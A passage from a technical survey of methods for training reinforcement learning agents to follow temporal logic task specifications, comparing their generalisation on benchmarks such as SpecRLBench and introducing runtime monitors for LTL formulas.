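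The network has to learn what "until" and "and" mean from rewards alone, which Jackermeier and colleagues consider the method's main drawback. When they trained LTL2Action on tasks of increasing difficulty, they had to include varied formulas from the start so that it would encounter all the operators. The network should handle new letters in a familiar tree with little difficulty, but it is more likely to fail on a new tree shape, which combines operators in ways it was not trained on.

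An agent has less logic to learn from an automaton than from a formula, because the automaton's arrows show what each label does. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) therefore encodes automata instead of formulas. Its method, RAD-embeddings, uses deterministic finite automata, which accept or reject finite runs and, from any state, have exactly one next state for each label. These automata can express some tasks that LTL cannot, such as toggling a light switch an even number of times.

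Large automata are difficult to process, however, and joining five ten-state tasks with "and" can produce an automaton with 100,000 states. Yalcinkaya and colleagues keep the five automata separate and connect their starting states to a single "and" node, so the network processes about 50 states and the arrows between them. Messages travel backwards along the arrows, from later states towards the starting states, and learned attention weights determine how much each neighbour contributes. The vector at the "and" node becomes the code for the task. After each step of a run, the program makes each automaton's current state its new starting state and simplifies what remains.

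This encoder first trains in a one-state environment like LTL2Action's, where its only job is to output labels that bring every automaton to acceptance. It needs a supply of practice automata, but there are infinitely many and no neutral way to sample them, and changing a single arrow can turn one task into a very different one. The generator relies on the fact that every path through an automaton is a series of reach-avoid steps:

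1. Draw a chain of such steps, with short chains more likely than long ones. At each state of the chain, a label has no effect with probability 0.9. Otherwise it is equally likely to advance the task or to break it.
2. Redirect some randomly chosen transitions, which can create shortcuts, loops and ways to recover from a mistake.
3. Remove any exits from the accepting state and simplify the automaton.

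The results are called "reach-avoid derived" (RAD) automata. The encoder then stays frozen while training in the real environment adjusts the rest of the policy. Policies without a pre-trained encoder barely learned on the letter grid, probably because they had to learn to move and to interpret automata at the same time. Freezing the encoder also worked better than continuing to train it, and cut training time by about 20 per cent.

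The training automata are varied, so an unfamiliar automaton should be less of a problem for this method than an unfamiliar tree is for LTL2Action. Training used at most five automata at once, each with at most ten states, so larger tasks require extrapolation. The encoder's input cannot represent a new atomic proposition, and finite automata cannot evaluate tasks that never end.

### From a path to a sequence of subgoals

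In GCRL-LTL, which Qiu, Mao and Zhu published in 2023, the policy does not take the formula as input. It learns to reach one proposition at a time, such as green. Given a new formula, a program builds its Büchi automaton, puts learned weights on the arrows, searches for the best path to an accepting loop and calls the policy for each subgoal on that path. An unseen formula therefore changes the search but gives the policy nothing new to interpret. The policy is more likely to fail when a step requires a combination of propositions, because it practised them one at a time. Jackermeier and Abate also note that the search ignores prohibitions, which only take effect during the run, so in their example of a choice between green and yellow, the program may pick the riskier route.

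DeepLTL gives the policy the whole path and trains it without formulas. At the start of each episode, a program draws a random sequence of subgoals, each with a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid. The agent earns +1 for completing the sequence and −1 for hitting a label in the current avoid set, and either event ends the episode. Training starts with single targets and moves on to longer sequences with labels to avoid once the agent performs well. Training also produces a value function, which estimates the discounted reward the policy will collect from a given state on a given sequence.

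For a test formula, the program lists the subgoal sequences of all paths from the automaton's current state to an accepting loop. The policy follows the sequence with the highest value. Because violations count as −1, this value is at most the discounted probability of completing the sequence, so a sequence with a high risk of violation gets a low value even if it is short. Prohibitions therefore affect which sequence the agent chooses as well as how it acts while following it.

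The encoder for these sequences has two parts. One learns a vector for each label and adds up the vectors in each set, so the order within a set makes no difference. The other, a recurrent network, processes the subgoals from last to first so that the current one comes at the end and has the most influence. For endless tasks, the program cuts the sequence off after a fixed number of repetitions. Tasks like F G green need the automaton's jumps, which become an extra action that doesn't move the robot.

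The avoid sets can be too strict. In "reach blue and reach green, in either order", a path that visits blue first would have green in its avoid set, although reaching green early does no harm. Jackermeier and Abate therefore keep a label in the avoid set only if it would lower the estimated value by at least a threshold λ. A higher threshold lets the agent deviate more from the chosen path.

DeepLTL should handle new operators, because translating the formula into an automaton has already removed them, but its recurrent network may perform poorly on sequences longer than those in training. Labels are another weak point. If ten propositions can hold in any combination, there are 1,024 labels, each with its own vector, and training never adjusts the vectors of labels that don't appear in it.

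StructLTL, published by Jackermeier and colleagues in February 2026, addresses the problem with labels. A program converts each set of labels into a short Boolean formula, using the Quine–McCluskey algorithm from digital circuit design. The formula is always a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative joins propositions or their negations by "and". The encoder follows this structure, starting from one vector per proposition, applying a learned transformation for "not", combining the vectors within each alternative and then combining the alternatives. An agent that has learned to carry a crate and to carry a vase thus has a starting point for "carry both". If a target offers a choice, the program makes a separate sequence for each option and selects one by its value.

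StructLTL also replaces the recurrent network with attention. It compares the current subgoal's code with the code of every subgoal in the sequence, and better matches change the current code more. A fixed penalty grows with distance, so distant subgoals usually have less effect. Reach-avoid sequences in training contain at most two subgoals, so a long chain is still very different from what the agent saw in training. New propositions also remain a problem because they have no vector.

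All these automaton methods must build the automaton before the run begins, and its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. In a simulated warehouse where a robot moves crates and vases, Jackermeier and colleagues found that building the automaton took 354 to 421 milliseconds, depending on the depth of the task, while one pass through the policy network took 0.2 milliseconds. The program builds the automaton only once per formula.

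### One subgoal at a time, with safety as a constraint

GenZ-LTL, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time*, also extracts subgoals from the automaton but gives the policy only the current one. Each training episode consists of one subgoal drawn uniformly from all possible subgoals, so a long formula at test time only gives the policy more subgoals of the kind it was trained on.

The method also changes how the agent learns to avoid things. With rewards of +1 for success and −1 for entering a forbidden zone, an agent may trade safety for success. Ignoring discounting, a cautious route that succeeds in 80 per cent of runs and runs out of time in the rest earns 0.80 on average. A risky route that succeeds in 92 per cent and enters a forbidden zone in 8 per cent earns 0.84, so training favours it.

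GenZ-LTL treats safety as a constraint instead. A function h is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. For a policy π, the reachability value

V_h(s) = maxₜ h(sₜ), starting from s₀ = s,

is the worst value of h along the run. One unsafe state makes it positive, and no later success can bring it down again. From states where some policy can keep V_h at or below zero, the agent maximises its reward subject to that limit. From all other states, where a violation is unavoidable, it makes V_h as small as possible. Training does not know in advance which states are which, so in practice each update seeks more reward while keeping an average of the violation measure within a limit. The constraint is therefore strict in the objective but only approximate in the trained agent.

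GenZ-LTL can also simplify the sensor readings. On the coloured floor, a lidar measures the distance to each colour in many directions. Once the program has fixed a subgoal, it passes the policy two sets of readings, one for the colour to reach and one that combines all the colours to avoid. If green and yellow are both to be avoided, and are 3 and 1.5 units away in some direction, the combined reading is 1.5. The readings don't identify which colour the policy is approaching, so swapping the colours in a formula doesn't produce unfamiliar inputs.

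This reduction requires the same sensors for every proposition and a sensible way to merge their readings. The warehouse meets neither condition, because the robot observes objects and regions differently and the proposition "carrying a crate" does not refer to a place. The policy there receives the subgoal as a string of bits, and new combinations of propositions become a problem again.

Some subgoals turn out to be impossible, so the program uses a timer. If the agent has not reached a subgoal in the allotted time, the program switches to another one that the automaton allows.

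### One formula in two designs

The table shows how LTL2Action and GenZ-LTL handle the magenta formula on a run that passes through magenta, yellow and blue. As before, φ is the whole formula and ψ is its inner part, ¬g U b.

| Event | Task input in LTL2Action | Task input in GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Start on empty floor | code for φ, from a tree of 11 nodes | distances to magenta; distances to the nearer of green and yellow |
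| Robot enters magenta | code for ψ, from a tree of 4 nodes | distances to blue; distances to green |
| Robot crosses yellow | code for ψ | distances to blue; distances to green |
| Robot enters blue | none: the formula is true | none: the automaton accepts |

LTL2Action's policy also receives the lidar readings for all four colours throughout. On the way to magenta, its input therefore includes both where blue is and the fact that blue comes next, while the input to GenZ-LTL's policy includes neither.

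The standard floor has two zones of each colour, so this difference can affect the route. Suppose one magenta zone is 2 units from the robot and 9 from the nearest blue zone, while the other is 3 units from the robot and 2 from blue. The journey to blue is 11 units through the nearer magenta zone and 5 through the other. LTL2Action can learn to choose the shorter journey, but GenZ-LTL has no basis for preferring it.

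If the tester nests three more "until" steps inside the formula, the larger tree may have a shape that LTL2Action was never trained on. But GenZ-LTL's policy still receives one colour to reach and a combined reading of what to avoid.

### The dispute over short-sightedness

Vaezipoor and colleagues called methods that solve each subtask separately "myopic" and showed the harm with a small example. Two rooms each contain a blue square. One also has a red square and the other a green one, and each door locks behind the agent. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. A policy that receives only "go to blue" has no basis for choosing a room, so it succeeds in half of the tasks, while one that receives the whole formula can always succeed. In a milder example from Yalcinkaya and colleagues, the agent must visit orange and then green, and going to the nearer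 orange square only takes it further from green.

Searching the automaton does not solve this, because "reach orange" is a single arrow in the automaton, whichever orange square the agent goes to. GCRL-LTL can therefore find the best order of subgoals and still send the agent to the wrong orange square.

The opposing argument is that an agent has far fewer single subgoals to practise than sequences. The letter grid's 132 subgoals make 17,424 sequences of two, if letters may repeat, and about 2.3 million sequences of three. A policy trained on single subgoals can practise all 132 many times, but a policy that receives whole sequences will mostly meet sequences it has not seen before. Vaezipoor and colleagues conceded in 2021 that their agent had the harder learning problem and that one might expect a myopic agent to generalise better, though their experiments did not show this. *One Subgoal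 at a Time* claims that solving single subgoals is more effective, provided that training handles safety properly.

That claim is hard to test in isolation, because GenZ-LTL differs from DeepLTL in its treatment of safety and its simplified sensor readings as well as in how far ahead its policy can plan. Jackermeier and colleagues found that GenZ-LTL did notably worse on the coloured floor without the simplified readings, so at least part of its advantage comes from a simplification that someone has to design for each environment.

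Jackermeier and colleagues also directly tested how much planning ahead helps. In their version of the floor, all green zones disappear when the robot first enters purple. The formula for the task "visit purple and visit green" allows either order, but the robot can only succeed by visiting green first. GenZ-LTL succeeded in about half of the runs and StructLTL in 95 per cent. The automaton does not show that green will disappear, because this is a property of the floor, not the formula. The researchers designed this trap themselves, so the result shows how much a lack of foresight can reduce success, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary tasks contain such traps.

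In a more controlled comparison, a version of StructLTL without the later subgoals in its input learned quickly at first but then levelled off below the full version. This suggests that a single subgoal is easier to learn from but limits what the agent can eventually achieve. The better design depends on how strongly early choices restrict later ones in the environment and how far the test formulas go beyond the practised sequences. Agents that look ahead can also get stuck when the next zone is unreachable, because DeepLTL and StructLTL keep to their chosen sequence until the automaton changes state and have no timer to make the agent try another.

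### Predicting the policy from the task's number

An inductive task family has no new formula to encode, so GenRL uses the task's number instead. It produces a separate policy for each task, on the assumption that if the tasks change by a fixed rule, good policies for them will too. If θᵢ is the list of all the numerical parameters of the policy for task i, the next list is

θᵢ₊₁ = κₘ ⊙ θᵢᵐ + ... + κ₁ ⊙ θᵢ + κ₀.

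The powers and the products ⊙ apply to each parameter separately. The coefficients κ are the same for every task, so a rule of degree two has three coefficients per policy parameter, however many tasks there are. GenRL obtains a policy for an unseen task by starting from the base policy θ₀ and applying the rule as many times as needed.

A rule can succeed on every training task and still fail soon afterwards. In the invented family above, without the obstacle, the car's goal in task Tᵢ is at x = 20 − i, with a tolerance of 1 unit. One policy parameter, c, could be the x-coordinate towards which the car steers. With κ₁ = 1 and κ₀ = −1, the rule subtracts 1 from c each time, which is correct for every task. With κ₁ = 0.99, c is off by 0.2 in T₁ and by 0.73 in T₄. The car still succeeds in all five training tasks, but from T₆ onwards the error exceeds 1 unit and the car misses the goal.

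The original version of GenRL learns the coefficients by reinforcement learning. It applies the current rule to produce a policy for every training task, runs the policies and adjusts the coefficients to increase their total reward. Subramanian explains why this becomes unstable as training tasks are added. Early in training the rule produces poor policies, whose rewards give little information about how to improve it. The rewards are also noisy, and those from different tasks can conflict, since a change that helps T₂ also alters every later policy. The procedure also depends on one particular learning algorithm, augmented random search, which tries small random changes and follows those that increase the reward. When that algorithm performs poorly on a long task, learning the rule suffers too.

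The version that Subramanian reports in 2026 separates the two problems:

1. Train a separate "teacher" policy for each training task, keeping the parameters of neighbouring teachers close together. Two networks can behave identically with very different parameters, and no simple rule would then lead from one to the other.
2. Collect states from each teacher's successful runs, from exploration and from varied starting positions. A confidence model discards states where the teacher may be unreliable, and the teacher's action becomes the correct answer for each remaining state.
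3. Adjust the coefficients until the policies that the rule produces choose the same actions as the teachers.

The last step is ordinary supervised learning, which uses a stable target instead of noisy rewards. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the teachers, so a stronger one can be swapped in without changing how the rule is learned. Subramanian reports that training scales better to more tasks and that zero-shot generalisation improves on several long tasks, but the outline gives no figures.

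Even with good teachers, a polynomial does not suit every family of tasks. Subramanian expects difficulties when behaviour branches or changes abruptly from one task to the next, and plans to study richer rules. The car has this problem when the obstacle is back on the floor. The teachers for T₀ to T₄ all drive straight to the goal, and a teacher for the last task, T₁₉, would too. Even a rule that matched all six perfectly would contain no information about the detour that T₈ to T₁₂ require.

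## How much do agents lose on held-out formulas?

The loss in success rate on held-out formulas ranges from none to almost total in SpecRLBench, a benchmark that Guo and colleagues published in April 2026 to compare methods under equal conditions. When GenZ-LTL controlled a robot arm, its success rate was 100 per cent on both short formulas and longer, unfamiliar ones. On a grid of letters, LTL2Action's success rate fell from 59 to 1 per cent.

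### The three worlds and the training

The 19 environment variants come from three worlds:

- The letter grid is the one from the tests of LTL2Action, again with a limit of 75 steps. An agent that walks off one side reappears on the opposite one. In one variant, it sees only the squares near it.
- The coloured floor has blue, green, magenta and yellow zones and a limit of 1,000 steps. The robot can be a point that turns and drives, a car with two separately powered wheels, or a four-legged "ant" whose policy sets the torque at each joint. It senses the zones by lidar or through a forward-facing camera. The zones can stand still or move, and several robots can share the floor.
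- The third world is a robot arm with seven joints, surrounded by coloured regions whose distance and direction it senses. A formula can restrict the gripper alone, or the gripper and the rest of the arm separately, as in "reach magenta with the gripper, and until then keep the arm out of green and yellow". The arm never has to grasp anything, because the benchmark tests temporal logic and not manual skill.

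Guo and colleagues ran the published code of LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL, RAD-embeddings, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL with the same network sizes, using three hidden layers of 64 units for the policy and two for the value function. They trained each method for 15 million steps. Equal sizes suit some methods better than others. GCRL-LTL normally has layers of 512, 1,024 and 256 units, which they had kept in *One Subgoal at a Time*, the paper that introduced GenZ-LTL.

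Each score is an average over five training runs with different random seeds and 100 test runs per seed. For tasks that can end, Guo and colleagues report the rates of success, violation and unfinished runs, and the average number of steps to success. Only successful runs count towards that average, so a weak agent can still get a good one. On the short letter formulas, LTL2Action has the lowest average, 6.5 steps, although it failed in 41 per cent of runs. It may have succeeded only on the easy layouts. For endless tasks, the paper reports the violation rate and the number of visits to accepting states of the automaton, averaged over the runs without a violation.

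### The two groups of formulas

For each world, five formulas count as in-distribution and five as out-of-distribution. The magenta formula is one of the in-distribution formulas for the coloured floor. These formulas have two or three goals each, whereas all the out-of-distribution ones have five. One of the latter is

F y ∧ (¬(y ∨ g) U (b ∧ F(m ∧ (¬y U (g ∧ F b))))).

The robot must reach blue before entering yellow or green. After that it must go to magenta, from there to green without crossing yellow, and then back to blue. It must also visit yellow at some point.

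The label "in-distribution" fits some methods better than others. GenZ-LTL trains on single subgoals and never receives a formula, so both groups of formulas should be about equally close to its training. LTL2Action trains on whole formulas, and Guo and colleagues connected their environments to its original training code. If that code still used the original formula generators, which cannot produce the magenta formula, that formula was already out of distribution for LTL2Action, which could explain part of its poor start. Formula length alone does not make LTL2Action fail, since one version did well on six-step chains in the original tests.

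Some formulas also forbid less than they appear to. Another of the in-distribution formulas for the floor, ¬(g ∨ y) U ((¬g U m) ∧ F b), is equivalent to (¬g U m) ∧ F b, which requires only that the robot reach magenta before green and visit blue at some point. The opening ¬(g ∨ y) looks like a ban on green and yellow, but it adds no constraint because "until" is satisfied at once if its right-hand side already holds at the first step. The robot is therefore free to visit yellow at any time.

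A robot can also break a ban that follows an "eventually" without violating the formula. In the five-goal formula above, a robot that crosses yellow on its way from magenta to green can still satisfy the formula by returning to magenta and trying again. All five out-of-distribution formulas for the floor have such a ban in their second half, but only one of the in-distribution formulas does. The violation rates on the longer formulas may therefore understate how often robots drove where they should not have.

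### Success on familiar and unfamiliar formulas

The table gives success rates in per cent, first on the in-distribution formulas and then on the out-of-distribution ones.

| Method | Letter grid | Coloured floor | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 → 1 | 58 → 4 | 37 → 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 → 66 | 85 → 63 | 90 → 82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 91 → 79 | 92 → 69 | 96 → 75 |
| DeepLTL | 83 → 70 | 84 → 71 | 98 → 95 |
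| GenZ-LTL | 98 → 94 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 |

The largest and smallest losses fit the agents' designs. LTL2Action, whose network has to interpret the whole formula, lost the most, and GenZ-LTL, whose policy receives one subgoal at a time, lost the least. Guo and colleagues attribute the drops to automata and subgoal sequences unlike those in training. Five goals also give an agent more chances to fail than two or three, so part of each drop would occur even if nothing in the longer formulas were unfamiliar.

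Scores on in-distribution formulas are a poor guide to how methods rank on held-out ones. On the coloured floor, RAD-embeddings beat DeepLTL by 8 points on in-distribution formulas but trailed it by 2 on held-out ones. On the arm, DeepLTL led by 2 points on in-distribution formulas and by 20 on held-out ones.

The agents also failed in different ways. On the longer letter formulas, DeepLTL violated the formula in 3 per cent of runs and left 27 per cent unfinished. Its successful runs took an average of 14 of the 75 steps allowed, so the unfinished ones were probably stuck rather than slow. The time limit mattered more on the coloured floor, where LTL2Action's few successful runs took an average of 824 of the 1,000 steps allowed. On the arm, GCRL-LTL left hardly any runs unfinished but violated the formula in 17 per cent. GenZ-LTL violated the longer formulas in at most 1 per cent of runs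 in any of the three worlds. It needed about twice as many steps for them as for the short ones (499 against 253 on the floor), roughly in line with the number of goals.

### Endless tasks

Guo and colleagues tested only GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL on the endless tasks, because LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings cannot handle them. The tasks cover three kinds of behaviour. In a response task, the agent must visit a second region after every visit to the first. In a recurrence task, it must keep returning to several regions, and in a persistence task, it must enter a region and stay there. Every task also includes a permanent ban, such as "never enter yellow or magenta". The table gives the violation rate in per cent, with the average number of visits to accepting states in brackets.

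| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, response | 47 (6.2) | 21 (26.0) | 1 (60.5) |
| Letters, recurrence | 56 (2.2) | 37 (13.0) | 3 (49.5) |
| Floor, response | 44 (30.4) | 32 (43.9) | 5 (55.8) |
| Floor, recurrence | 46 (30.3) | 34 (44.6) | 4 (54.9) |
| Floor, persistence | 23 (2,048) | 17 (7,039) | 4 (8,042) |
| Arm, response | 20 (9.6) | 6 (9.4) | 1 (13.1) |
| Arm, recurrence | 25 (9.6) | 6 (8.4) | 0 (12.0) |
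| Arm, persistence | 18 (1.9) | 3 (0.8) | 0 (1.0) |

On the floor, GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL each violated short finite formulas in 9 per cent of runs. On the recurrence tasks, they did so in 46 and 34 per cent of runs, respectively. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety is harder to maintain over long runs and that treating it as a constraint during training helps. Only GenZ-LTL does this. The other two methods use a threshold to decide when to obey a ban, and the best threshold may differ between formulas.

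However, the endless runs give an agent far more opportunities to break a rule. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, they lasted ten times as long as a training episode, or 10,000 steps on the floor, and the persistence counts above require runs of a similar length. A DeepLTL robot that broke no rule completed about 45 rounds of a recurrence task, or some 90 trips between two zones. If 34 per cent of runs fail over 90 trips, the risk per trip is about 0.5 per cent, compared with between 3 and 4 per cent per goal on the short finite formulas. DeepLTL's risk per goal therefore did not rise on endless tasks, and its failures accumulated over many fairly safe trips. GCRL-LTL's risk per goal did rise on the letter grid, where it broke the ban in 56 per cent of recurrence runs although it completed only about two rounds of five letters in the surviving runs.

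The response and recurrence rows for the floor are almost identical because the three response formulas are equivalent to the three recurrence formulas. For example, one response task is "visit blue again and again, and after every blue visit green", and the matching recurrence task is "visit blue again and again, and visit green again and again". Any infinite run that satisfies one also satisfies the other. The arm uses the same list when the formulas restrict only the gripper. These rows show that the scores are repeatable to within a few points, but not how agents cope with two kinds of behaviour.

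*One Subgoal at a Time* measures persistence by counting how many steps in a row the agent had spent in the required region when the run ended. GenZ-LTL's score of 8,042 on the floor means the robot usually found its zone and stayed there. If the count works the same way for the arm, a value near 1 means the gripper had rarely settled in its region by the end. GenZ-LTL's violation rate of zero with the arm would then mean that the arm avoided everything forbidden but didn't do its task.

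### Longer chains and more alternatives

Another set of tests on the letter grid varies one feature of the formula at a time. The first series has goals but no bans, as in F(a ∧ F l), with sequences of 2 to 10 goals. Success fell steadily with length for LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL. Guo and colleagues then replaced each goal with a choice, as in F((a ∨ b) ∧ F(k ∨ l)). A choice makes the task easier in principle, since the agent can go to whichever letter is nearer, and successful runs often became shorter. But LTL2Action and DeepLTL succeeded less often. An agent that ignored the second option would still have satisfied the formula, so the difficulty must have come from how these methods process the formula.

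A program can calculate the shortest possible route on a grid, so this test also compares the agents' routes with the optimum. Some methods came close to it. GCRL-LTL took about the same number of steps per goal however many options it had, which suggests that its learned weights do not always lead it to the best path through the automaton.

The second series adds bans, as in ¬(a ∨ b) U c, and varies how many letters the agent must avoid on the way to each goal. Success fell with longer chains and more forbidden letters. Violations rose substantially for every method except GenZ-LTL, which had the fewest violations but still succeeded less often as the formulas grew.

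*One Subgoal at a Time* had already tested long chains on the coloured floor, using up to 12 goals without bans, or up to five with a ban on the way to each, and doubling the usual time limit. GenZ-LTL again held up best, while DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL declined faster. LTL2Action did better than those two on the chains without bans, which seems at odds with its very poor results on SpecRLBench's five-goal formulas. The paper's explanation is that a chain of "eventually" operators makes a simple tree, however long it is. Nested mixtures of operators are evidently harder for LTL2Action than long chains.

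The same paper tested a formula with an impossible option, ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), on a floor where blue and green never overlap. Blue and green were placed nearer to the robot than magenta, so its value estimates usually favoured the impossible option. The other methods got stuck on that option, while GenZ-LTL's timer let it switch to magenta.

### Harder worlds with familiar formulas

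The tests that vary the robot, its sensors or the movement of the zones use in-distribution formulas, so they do not measure generalisation to new formulas. Success fell and violations rose when the point robot was replaced by the car, and again when the car was replaced by the ant. The same happened when a camera replaced lidar, when the agent on the letter grid could see only nearby squares, when the zones moved, and when formulas restricted the whole arm instead of only the gripper.

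These results mostly reflect how hard each world is to learn, since each robot needs its own trained agent. Guo and colleagues attribute the declines to the difficulty of learning control and learning to act on images. Moving zones add another kind of uncertainty, because a route that was safe when the robot set out may not be safe a few seconds later.

*One Subgoal at a Time* changed the floor in simpler ways, with larger zones and with one to five zones of each colour instead of two. The formulas had one goal and two colours to avoid on the way to it. Every method did worse as zones covered more of the floor, but GenZ-LTL kept the highest success rate and the lowest violation rate.

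### Several robots on one floor

With several robots, both the formulas and the environment are new. Guo and colleagues took policies trained with one robot and used them to control two robots on the same floor. The robots share a single formula, but each has its own set of propositions. A program builds one automaton for the pair, follows the shortest path through it and gives each robot its part of the current subgoal. Collisions do not count. Guo and colleagues left out LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings because these methods encode the whole task, and it is unclear how to divide that encoding between two robots.

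| Kind of formula | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate goals for each robot | 60 | 63 | 80 |
| Shared goals, reached together | 44 | 51 | 69 |
| Some of each | 63 | 57 | 80 |

The scores in the first row are lower than the single-robot scores would suggest. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98 per cent of runs on short formulas with one robot, so two independent robots with similar tasks should both succeed in about 96 per cent. The same calculation gives 71 per cent for DeepLTL and 72 per cent for GCRL-LTL. One possible cause is the choice of the shortest path, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge may not be the best way to divide the work.

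On shared goals, few runs broke a rule, but between 30 and 52 per cent ran out of time. A typical formula requires both robots to be in blue at the same time, then both in yellow, then both in green. The robots can do this reliably only if the one that arrives first waits for the other, and none of these methods lets them communicate. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the policies interpret formulas.

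On endless tasks with two robots, GenZ-LTL broke a ban in 6 to 8 per cent of runs, GCRL-LTL in 25 to 27 per cent and DeepLTL in 17 to 48 per cent. The published visit counts are in the thousands for response tasks but below 30 for persistence tasks. This is the reverse of the pattern with one robot, so the two labels may have been swapped.

### Do other papers find the same?

GenZ-LTL has the highest success rate in every column of the main comparison. The same four researchers developed GenZ-LTL and SpecRLBench, chose the formulas, and adjusted the settings of the competing methods. This is common in the field and is not evidence of unfairness, but it makes results from other researchers more valuable.

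*One Subgoal at a Time*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, is only a partial check. It compares the same five methods on 16 formulas, taking eight from the DeepLTL paper and adding eight harder ones with longer chains and more bans. The average success rates in per cent, from the first eight to the harder eight, are:

| Method | Letter grid | Coloured floor |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 62 → 24 | 57 → 16 |
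| GCRL-LTL | 87 → 65 | 88 → 70 |
| RAD-embeddings | 90 → 82 | 94 → 70 |
| DeepLTL | 87 → 76 | 91 → 87 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 → 95 | 99 → 98 |

(The printed average for LTL2Action on the harder floor formulas is 12, but its four scores average 16.)

The overall pattern is the same as in SpecRLBench. The main difference is that DeepLTL lost only 4 points on the floor here, compared with 13 in SpecRLBench. The choice of formulas probably explains much of this. Three of the four harder floor formulas begin with "eventually", so a robot that makes a mistake can always start again, and DeepLTL succeeded in 89 to 91 per cent of runs on them. The fourth begins with a ban on magenta and yellow, and DeepLTL succeeded in 78 per cent of runs on it.

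The violation rates for GCRL-LTL must include something other than broken formulas. Six of the 16 formulas consist only of parts that begin with "eventually", so no finite run can break them. DeepLTL, RAD-embeddings and GenZ-LTL have violation rates of zero on all six, but GCRL-LTL has rates of between 2 and 15 per cent. Its count may include entries into zones that the agent was supposed to avoid on its chosen path. If SpecRLBench counts violations the same way, the rates it gives for GCRL-LTL are too high.

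Jackermeier and colleagues provide a better check. They built StructLTL, and their group includes both developers of DeepLTL. They trained LTL2Action, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL themselves for 20 million steps, and tested ten seeds with 512 runs each. Four of their formulas match four in *One Subgoal at a Time* except for the colours. In each cell below, the first figure is from the developers of GenZ-LTL and the second is from Jackermeier and colleagues.

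| Formula | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F b ∧ (¬b U (g ∧ F y)) | 13 / 18 | 89 / 87 | 99 / 92 |
| ¬(m ∨ y) U (b ∧ F g) | 39 / 51 | 88 / 85 | 97 / 93 |
| ¬g U ((b ∨ m) ∧ (¬g U y)) | 82 / 75 | 91 / 94 | 99 / 99 |
| ((g ∨ b) → (¬y U m)) U y | 94 / 91 | 97 / 96 | 100 / 100 |

The scores agree closely, especially for DeepLTL, so its lower scores in the papers on GenZ-LTL do not seem to result from a competitor training it carelessly. The gaps for GenZ-LTL are probably due to the trap described earlier, where entering purple removes the green zones. Jackermeier and colleagues used their floor with this trap, and purple replaces magenta in these formulas. GenZ-LTL lost 7 and 4 points on the two formulas that require green and none on the two that do not.

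GenZ-LTL's lead disappears when tasks depend more heavily on that trap. On three further tasks, it succeeded in 49 to 65 per cent of runs, against 78 to 89 for DeepLTL and 92 to 94 for StructLTL. On a longer task that requires red, yellow and green in that order, and purple at any point, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 13 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 47 and StructLTL in 81. SpecRLBench contains no trap of this kind, so its scores cannot reveal this weakness. It also omits StructLTL, which appeared two months earlier.

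The ranking changes again in the simulated warehouse. Across its ten finite tasks, StructLTL had an average success rate of 93 per cent, DeepLTL 77, GenZ-LTL 75 and LTL2Action 41. GenZ-LTL could not use its simplified sensor readings there. Its worst result was on a task that requires the robot to pick up a crate and not put it down before reaching region B. It succeeded in 6 per cent of runs on that task, compared with 95 per cent for StructLTL.

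In the warehouse, Jackermeier and colleagues also trained agents on goals that join at most two propositions and tested them on goals that join three, such as carrying a crate and a vase while standing in region A. StructLTL succeeded in 95 to 97 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 70 to 78 and GenZ-LTL in 57 to 77. When the robot also had to put both objects down in the same region, the success rates were 77 to 96 per cent for StructLTL, 45 to 65 for GenZ-LTL and 4 to 12 for DeepLTL, which had learned no vectors for the unseen labels.

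## How is a broken specification detected from a run?

A monitor is a program that reads a run step by step and reports whether the run has satisfied or broken its specification. It needs only the run's labels, so it works even when nobody can analyse the agent's neural network. A monitor checks only runs that took place, while model checking examines every possible run of a system and can prove that none breaks a rule. Model checking needs an exact model of the system to do this.

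Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define what a monitor may conclude from a run that could still continue. After each step, it gives one of three verdicts:

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of the run satisfies the formula;
- broken, if no continuation satisfies it;
- undecided, if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

The first two verdicts are final, so monitoring can stop once either is reached. In the magenta task, the verdict is undecided while φ or ψ remains. The run that touched green between magenta and blue has violated the specification from that step on.

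### Building the monitor

For any LTL formula, a program can construct the monitor in three steps:

1. Build one Büchi automaton for the formula and another for its negation.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which some infinite sequence of labels would still be accepted.
3. Feed the labels of the run to both automata, keeping track of every state each could be in. If the formula's automaton has no marked state left, the verdict is "broken". If the negation's automaton has none left, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise it is "undecided".

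For ¬g U b, a step on empty floor leaves marked states in both automata. A step in green removes them from the formula's automaton, and a step in blue removes them from the negation's. The second automaton is needed to distinguish a satisfied formula from an undecided one. Bauer and colleagues take a formula of the same form from software engineering, "no new thread until initialisation is complete", and obtain a monitor with three states, one for each verdict.

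In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. To see how large monitors are in practice, Bauer and colleagues built them for 97 LTL formulas from a collection of common software specifications. For 43 of the formulas, the monitor had a single state with the verdict "undecided", so no finite run could show whether the formula was satisfied or violated. The other 54 monitors had about as many states as their formulas had symbols.

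Progression can produce the same verdicts, but only if the program detects when the remaining formula has become impossible to satisfy or certain to hold. For example, no run can satisfy "eventually blue, and never blue" (F b ∧ G ¬b), so the correct verdict is "broken" before the robot moves. On empty floor, however, the progression rules return the same formula after every step, so a program that reports a violation only when the formula becomes "false" stays undecided until the robot enters blue. Bauer and colleagues show that monitors that rely on a formula's written form in this way can report a violation late or never.

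### Which verdicts are possible

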